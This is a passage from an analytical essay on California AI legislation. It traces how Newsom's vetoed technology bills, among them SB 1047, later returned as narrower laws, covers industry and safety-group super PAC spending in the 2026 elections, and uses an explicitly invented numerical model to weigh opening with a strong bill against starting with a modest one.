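| SB 7 (2025), automated decisions at work | Notices about harmless tools and overly broad restrictions | The new bill covered only discipline and dismissal, and only employees | Signed SB 947 in 2026 |
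| AB 1064 (2025), children's chatbots | A possible total ban for minors | Risk assessments, default limits and parental controls | Signed SB 1119 in 2026 |
| AB 316 (2023), driverless trucks | Existing regulation was sufficient | Very little | Vetoed AB 2286 in 2024 |

The privacy bills show the simplest kind of revival, in which supporters drop the part the governor objected to and keep the rest. AB 3048 would have required web browsers and mobile operating systems to include a setting that tells businesses not to sell or share a user's personal information. In *AB 3048 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) supported the aim but did not want to impose a mandate on operating system developers. He noted that no major mobile system had such a setting, whereas most browsers either had one or could add it. The law he signed a year later does not cover mobile operating systems, according to Mondaq's *California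 Governor Newsom Signs Browser Opt Out Signal Bill*.

SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have regulated employers' use of software to make decisions about workers. It passed the Senate 28–9 and the Assembly 45–17 before Newsom vetoed it, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), which reproduces his veto message. He objected to making employers notify workers about "even the most innocuous tools" and to barring them from using customer ratings as the main data for decisions. He also wanted to see first how well some forthcoming privacy regulations worked. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reported that Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, disagreed with the veto but promised to consider the objections and work with the governor's office on a new proposal.

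SB 947 is much narrower than SB 7. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the bill leaves out hiring, promotions, job assignments and independent contractors, and requires a notice only after an employer has used the software to discipline or dismiss someone. But it keeps SB 7's central idea, human review. An employer that relies primarily on software for such a decision must have a person corroborate the result, and cannot use it if the person is unable to. Wiener gave up more when he dropped SB 1047's duty of care.

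The narrower text may not be why Newsom signed SB 947. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders had told Newsom their support for any presidential campaign would depend partly on nine AI bills. He signed seven of them, after vetoing several union-backed AI bills the year before. Mondaq reports that the California Chamber of Commerce still thought SB 947's definitions were too broad. A governor preparing to run for president might have signed a somewhat stronger bill too.

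The chatbot bills resemble Wiener's in one important respect, Newsom's promise to return to the subject. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot, which simulates a human relationship with its user, if it could foreseeably encourage self-harm, engage in sexual conversations or cause certain other harms. Newsom wrote in his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), that these restrictions might unintentionally lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He promised to work with legislators the next year on a bill that would build on SB 243, a milder chatbot law he had just signed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, co-wrote the 2026 bills with two others, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026).

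Newsom signed the main one, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It lets children use companion chatbots, but National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) lists many conditions. Operators must assess a new chatbot's risks before releasing it, and the default settings must limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. According to Mondaq, the law also requires independent audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue. SB 1119 therefore meets Newsom's objection but is still strict. His signing it also shows that by 2026 he had no fixed objection to audits or liability in an AI law, at least where children were concerned.

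SB 1119 had help that SB 53 lacked. A week after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, its supporters filed a ballot measure that reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. The group behind the measure, Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a different one, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Voters can pass a ballot measure without the governor's consent, so Newsom had a reason to prefer a bill he could influence. Lawsuits added pressure. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that legislators named the law after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide, and that Meta had agreed in August to pay up to $17 billion to settle a child safety case. OpenAI publicly supported SB 1119 on the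 day Newsom signed it.

### Why the truck bills failed twice

AB 316 would have required a human safety driver in heavy driverless trucks for at least five years. It passed the Senate 36–2 and the Assembly 69–4, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Those majorities were larger than SB 1047's, but Newsom vetoed both bills. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) quotes his view that existing rules "presently and sufficiently" governed the technology.

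In 2024, the Legislature sent Newsom a bill he called "nearly identical" to one he had vetoed in 2023. He vetoed it too, two days before he vetoed SB 1047. Newsom (2024), in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, wrote that his office had offered several rounds of amendments and that the bill's backers had not accepted them. He had promised in 2023 to keep working with the bill's author and sponsors, and he repeated the promise in 2024, so such a promise can easily lead to nothing.

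Newsom signed the later bills that addressed his main objections and vetoed the one that came back almost unchanged. SB 53 only partly fits this pattern, because it kept the computing threshold he had criticised. Cooperation with the governor's office may matter more. Newsom's staff took part in the talks that produced SB 53's final text, and McNerney offered to work with them on his new bill, whereas the truck bill's backers turned down his staff's suggestions. Newsom also thought the state did not need the truck bill, but he agreed with Wiener that it needed rules for frontier AI.

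### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Three of the four comparisons ended with a signature, but they can't show how often bills Newsom vetoes later become law, because they include only bills that someone revived. A fair count would also include bills whose authors gave up after the veto.

The sample is also tiny. Even if the four bills were a random sample of those Newsom vetoed, three successes would be statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 percent. The cases are not independent either, because the same governor, with the same ambitions, decided all of them. The count is also a matter of judgement, since SB 1119 differs so much from AB 1064 that one could reasonably call it a new bill.

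A proper rate would require a list of every bill Newsom vetoed, showing which ones their authors tried again and how much they changed. According to Mondaq, he rejected three more AI and privacy bills in 2026, partly because he thought them too broad or impractical. Those vetoes cannot yet be counted either way, because another governor will decide what happens to any successors.

The cases show that Newsom can reject a technology bill and sign a successor about a year later, so SB 53's return was not extraordinary. But in every pair the stronger bill came first, so the cases don't show whether he would have signed the later bill if he had never received the earlier one.

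### New York and the European Union

New York is a limited test of whether SB 53 needed SB 1047's defeat. Its legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, without first losing one, which shows that a state's legislators do not need a defeat of their own before they act. But California's Legislature also passed SB 1047 on its first attempt. The obstacle in California was the governor, and New York's governor already had SB 53 to copy when she signed the RAISE Act.

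SB 1047 also affected New York. The state's legislators could read the bill, the veto message and the working group's March draft before they voted, so they could learn from California's defeat without a defeat of their own. New York's experience therefore cannot show what would have happened if SB 1047 had never existed.

Legislators in every state could read the companies' risk reports in 2025, but only California and New York enacted frontier safety laws that year. This is some evidence that AI progress alone was not enough to get such laws passed. The evidence is not strong, because most states have no large AI developers to regulate and many have legislatures more hostile to regulation.

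The European Union is a better example of independent action. It adopted its AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which shows that rules for powerful models did not depend on a Californian bill. But the European Union has a very different political system, with no governor who can veto bills, so its example is weak evidence of what Newsom would have signed.

### A transparency bill in 2024

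If Wiener had introduced something like SB 53 in February 2024 instead of SB 1047, the Legislature would almost certainly have passed it, since it passed a stronger bill that year. Newsom would have had good reasons to sign it, because he already favoured safety protocols and would probably have faced less opposition from the large companies. As Bommasani and colleagues note, California also enacted a law in 2024 that requires some providers of generative AI to watermark its output, so disclosure rules for AI were conceivable.

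But Newsom might still have vetoed a mild bill that autumn. He vetoed AB 3048, a modest privacy bill, nine days before SB 1047, because he thought developers should address design questions before regulators did. A transparency bill would also have reached him before the companies published their most worrying findings about biology, and before the European Code of Practice made safety documents routine for most of them. Opponents would have compared it with having no law, not with SB 1047. It also might not have stayed mild, because Bauer-Kahan's committee asked for audits in both of Wiener's bills and would probably have wanted them in this one.

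Newsom might well have signed a disclosure bill in 2024, but nobody can be confident that he would have, because Wiener never offered him one. If he would have signed it, the fight over SB 1047 delayed a disclosure law by about a year instead of preparing the way for it. This possibility is the most serious problem for the campaign claim.

### A veto with no working group

If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 with the same message but had asked no experts for advice, Wiener would still very probably have introduced another bill, and Newsom could have signed it. Newsom set up no expert group in his veto messages on AB 3048, SB 7 and AB 1064, and he signed a successor to each.

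The law's content and timing are much less certain. Without the group's report, Wiener would have had to propose the disclosure duties as his own idea, a few months after losing the much larger fight over SB 1047. Newsom would have needed other evidence to justify signing the bill, perhaps from the companies' own findings.

Such an effort could have stalled as the truck bills did, with two vetoes and no agreement on amendments. But Newsom could leave trucks to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which was already drafting rules for them. No state agency was drafting rules for frontier models, so another veto would have left a more obvious gap in regulation.

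Without the working group, California would probably have passed either a thinner law in 2025 or a fuller one in 2026. A bill still before the Legislature in the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face incident became public, could have ended up stronger than SB 53. But until then, California law would not have required any developer to publish a safety framework.

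## What does the episode imply for advocates' tactics?

Advocates can cite the episode to support bold demands, since SB 1047 came first, or compromise, since only the milder bill became law. People have drawn at least five tactics from it. Each depends on a causal claim and is worth copying only if that claim would also hold for another bill.

| Tactic | What must be true for it to work | Main doubt in California's case |
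|---|---|---|
| Open with an ambitious bill | Losing it leaves supporters better placed to pass a smaller one | Newsom might have signed a disclosure bill in 2024 |
| Start with a modest bill | It is much likelier to pass and does not block stronger laws later | Hochul used SB 53's text to weaken New York's act |
| Use an expert commission | The experts advise action and officials find their advice hard to ignore | Newsom chose the experts, and they could have advised waiting |
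| Seek a leading company's endorsement | Officials take it as a sign that the industry can live with the law | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite Anthropic's qualified support |
| Hold a narrow bill ready to grow | A report or event comes in time, and legislators accept the additions | Wiener knew roughly when the report would come |

Advocates cannot use all of these tactics at will. A commission like Newsom's needs a governor who wants one, and it helps if opponents want one too. According to Fortune (2024), Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of SB 1047, hoped in December 2024 that academics and technologists would inform policymakers, which is roughly what Newsom's working group did.

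A company whose endorsement is valuable can also ask for changes to a bill in return. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence SB 53 before endorsing it, according to state records reported by the San Francisco Public Press.

Holding a narrow bill ready worked well for Wiener, but he was waiting for a report with a published timetable. Advocates who wait for an accident or a scandal cannot know whether it will happen before the legislative session ends.

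### What supporters and critics say they learned

SB 53's sponsors mostly credit persistence and moderation. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) describes the signing as the conclusion of a "multi-year campaign", treating the two bills as a single effort. Adam Billen of Encode said SB 53 showed that "state regulation doesn't have to hinder AI progress", according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025). In the TechCrunch podcast episode *Why California's new AI safety law succeeded where SB 1047 failed*, he discussed the new approach as "transparency without liability".

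In Encode AI's July 2025 press release, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which had not sponsored SB 1047, said the working group's report had underscored a "growing consensus" on transparency. The release also presented SB 53 as a way to codify companies' existing promises, but SB 1047's supporters had made the same argument a year earlier (Kohler and Klaus, 2024, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*).

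Encode also learned that a bill its sponsors think reasonable can still face fierce opposition. During the fight over SB 1047, Sunny Gandhi told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive, because his group tried to choose "super-reasonable issues". In September 2025, after legislators had removed the audit requirement from SB 53, his colleague Nathan Calvin told Transformer that some opponents were "just never going to be happy".

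Critics of SB 1047 drew lessons from its contents and timing. Casado called it the worst of several hundred AI bills then before American legislators because it made developers liable. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, wanted more research and broader agreement before legislators imposed rules. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, Bailey (2024) also advised the industry to replace "reactive lobbying" with efforts to educate policymakers.

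Kohler and Klaus, who work on California policy at the Carnegie Endowment, were more sympathetic to the bill and partly blamed its drafting. The first version threatened developers with perjury penalties and used unfamiliar legal language that might have had far-reaching effects on open models. Wiener later changed both, but by then the bill was already a "lightning rod". Advocates can easily apply this lesson, since they lose little by leaving out a provocative clause they do not need.

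They also pointed out that developers already have a duty to take reasonable care under tort law, the general law under which people sue over harm. They wanted the next debate to focus less on whether to impose liability and more on what a careful developer should do. SB 53 partly follows this advice by requiring large developers to write down their practices.

Bailey's call for early agreement is sensible, but investors and executives mostly ignored Wiener's early attempts to consult them. Wiener guessed that they were busy or thought the bill would die quickly. They paid attention once SB 1047 looked likely to pass. An ambitious bill may therefore help by showing companies that its author can get a bill through the Legislature, so that they respond when he next consults them. A modest bill that looked likely to pass might have had the same effect and caused less anger.

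The veto left some supporters less willing to compromise. The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous sources in the campaign, complained that the industry had ignored every concession in SB 1047. It answered Dean Ball's proposal to split up the bill with a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise", and doubted that any hidden group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker version. This proved partly wrong, since Ball and some other critics later praised SB 53, but that bill was much weaker than SB 1047.

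### The cost of a public fight

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he had "supporters who are no longer supporters" because of SB 1047, but did not say who or how many. He still won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November 2026, although she had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan (Los Angeles Times, *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026). Pelosi had also opposed SB 1047. San Francisco is an unusual test of the political risk, though, because many of its voters work in technology, and Wiener said that some of them stopped him in the street to thank him.

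Other legislators have to worry about industry-funded campaign groups. Most of these are super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side is Leading the Future, the group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman that campaigned against New York's RAISE Act. According to Fortune (2025), it launched in August 2025 to support friendly state and national politicians from both parties and to oppose those it saw as holding back AI.

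By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Meta separately put $65 million into two super PACs that focused mostly on California, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

Supporters of regulation raised money too. Their main network, Public First, includes a group that had collected $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

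| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its power, because many of its candidates had safe seats. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of the groups' election records for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future also spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina.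 Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026 and blamed AI "oligarchs". His loss is an obvious warning to other legislators, but it is hard to say how much the attacks mattered, because Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress.

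The attack on Bores also hurt the attackers. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give to Leading the Future again. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Bores calling an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". He has an obvious motive to think so, but the results give him some support.

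The groups could still obstruct AI regulation. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, and an organised opponent can block a bill in Congress much more easily than supporters can pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded advocates after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### Would these groups have formed without SB 1047?

If SB 1047 provoked the industry into backing campaign groups, those groups' spending is one drawback of opening with an ambitious bill. The dates suggest that the bill was at most one cause among several.

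In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) announced on 14 December that Andreessen Horowitz would fund candidates for the first time, judging them only on technology. The firm would support those who favoured technological progress and oppose those who wanted to "choke off important technologies". Wiener introduced SB 1047 two months later. He had published an outline of the bill in September, so it could have influenced the firm's decision, but Horowitz named no bill and also complained about the regulation of cryptocurrency and biology.

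SB 1047 then gave the firm a specific bill to organise against. It set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. During that campaign, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policy was the greatest threat to technology startups. The fight over SB 1047 probably strengthened their interest in politics, and it certainly gave them practice at campaigning.

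Leading the Future explicitly modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Fairshake's success had emboldened the new group. AI companies would have had Fairshake's example to follow whatever Wiener did.

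They also had a more recent grievance than SB 1047, which they had defeated. The Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws less than two months before Leading the Future appeared. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) links the industry's spending to a growing patchwork of state rules.

A group like this would therefore very probably have formed without SB 1047, though perhaps later or with less money. Wiener's modest second bill did not prevent it either, since Leading the Future launched while the Legislature was considering SB 53. If advocates avoid an ambitious bill only to keep the industry out of elections, the industry may get involved anyway.

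### An illustrative choice between two strategies

Suppose an advocate must choose whether to start with a strong bill or a modest one. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the choice works.

A strong law is worth 10 to the advocate and a modest law is worth 4. A modest bill has a 50 percent chance of passing in each of two years, so the chance of a modest law by the end of the second year is 75 percent. Starting with a modest bill is therefore worth 0.75 × 4, or 3.

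A strong bill, worth 10, has a probability *p* of passing in the first year. If it fails, the advocate has a 60 percent chance of passing the modest bill, worth 4, in the second year, which gives an expected value of 0.6 × 4, or 2.4. Starting with the strong bill therefore has an expected value of 10*p* + 2.4(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 30 percent, opening strong is worth 4.68, much more than starting modest. If *p* is 5 percent, it is worth 2.78, slightly less. The two strategies are equal when *p* is about 8 percent. Opening strong can be worthwhile even when success is unlikely, because the strong law is so valuable and the advocate can still fall back on the modest one.

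This result depends on what happens after a defeat. The first row below repeats the original example, and each other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Value of starting modest | Value of opening strong if *p* is 30% | Value of *p* at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.0 | 4.68 | 8% |
| Defeat does not help: the modest bill's later chance is 50% | 3.0 | 4.40 | 12.5% |
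| Delay: any law passed in the second year is worth a quarter less | 2.75 | 4.26 | 12% |
| Backlash: defeat cuts the modest bill's later chance to 30% | 3.0 | 3.84 | 20% |
| Blocking: a state with no law after two years has a 20% chance of a strong one in the third, but a modest law removes that chance | 3.5 | 5.24 | 4% |
| Stepping stone: a modest law has a 30% chance of becoming a strong one in the third year | 4.35 | 5.44 | 13% |

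The original example assumes that a defeat helps, since it gives the modest bill a 60 percent chance of success after a strong bill fails and a 50 percent chance by itself. This assumption expresses in numbers the claim that SB 1047 paved the way. Without that advantage, the strong bill would need a better chance of success to be worth introducing first, but not a very high one.

Backlash matters more. If a defeat left no chance of even a modest law, *p* would have to be at least 30 percent to justify opening strong. A public fight can also do harm beyond the bill, for example by prompting opponents to form a campaign group that defeats allies in other states. An advocate should subtract that harm from the value of opening strong. In the original example with *p* at 30 percent, opening strong stops being the better choice once this harm exceeds 1.68 points.

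Opening with a strong bill looks better when a modest law would block stronger ones, because an advocate who starts modest is more likely to end up with the modest law and therefore the blockage. After Wiener weakened SB 1047, Eleveld and Jaisimha feared in *California SB 1047* (2024) that legislators would pass it and then ignore AI in later sessions, believing they had dealt with it. In November 2025, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* raised a similar concern about Congress adopting California's law for the whole country.

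A modest law can be worth having even if it makes a stronger one less likely. In the example, it is worse than no law only if it lowers the chance of a strong law by more than 40 percentage points. The evidence from real laws is mixed. SB 53 weakened New York's act, but Newsom has still asked how to strengthen California's. Andrew Gounardes, who accepted the weaker New York text, told the San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the result but did not consider the matter closed.

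The hardest number to estimate is *p*. The betting odds on SB 1047 just before the veto are no guide to its chances when Wiener introduced it, because he had softened the bill by then. An advocate who expects to compromise on a strong bill should value it at less than 10. People also disagree about the values. If the modest law were worth 8 instead of 4, opening with the strong bill would need a 23 percent chance of success to break even, and someone who thinks liability would do more harm than good would not want the strong law at all.

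### Public pressure and negotiation

Project Liberty attributed SB 53's passage to "collaboration over confrontation". Wiener's July 2025 letters to the companies fit that description. He promised a law that "enhances transparency while fostering the innovation that drives California's economy", and most of the companies stayed neutral. But the year before, he had fought many of the same companies in public and got a stronger bill through both houses, so they could no longer assume that he would fail if they ignored him.

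Polls showed that most people supported SB 1047 in 2024, but that was not enough to prevent Newsom's veto. One of the bill's backers told Frazier and colleagues that support had approached 80 percent in polls. That was probably the high end, since a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against, according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2025 more than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom in support of SB 53, KQED reported, which gave him some political credit for signing it.

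Pressure probably did more to keep the issue on the agenda and make it harder for Newsom to refuse again, while negotiation produced a text he would sign. A drawback of negotiation was the late cuts to SB 53, and the public cannot check which of them were necessary. The San Francisco Public Press asked for records of Wiener's contacts with the industry, but his office did not respond and legislative officials declined to release any. State law exempts legislators' correspondence from disclosure.

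SB 53's passage alone cannot show whether pressure or concessions mattered more. Wiener and his allies used both in both years, and much else changed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. SB 53 might have passed with half as much pressure, or with fewer concessions.

Ranking the tactics would require comparing many bills that used them in different combinations, including failed bills such as the two on driverless trucks.
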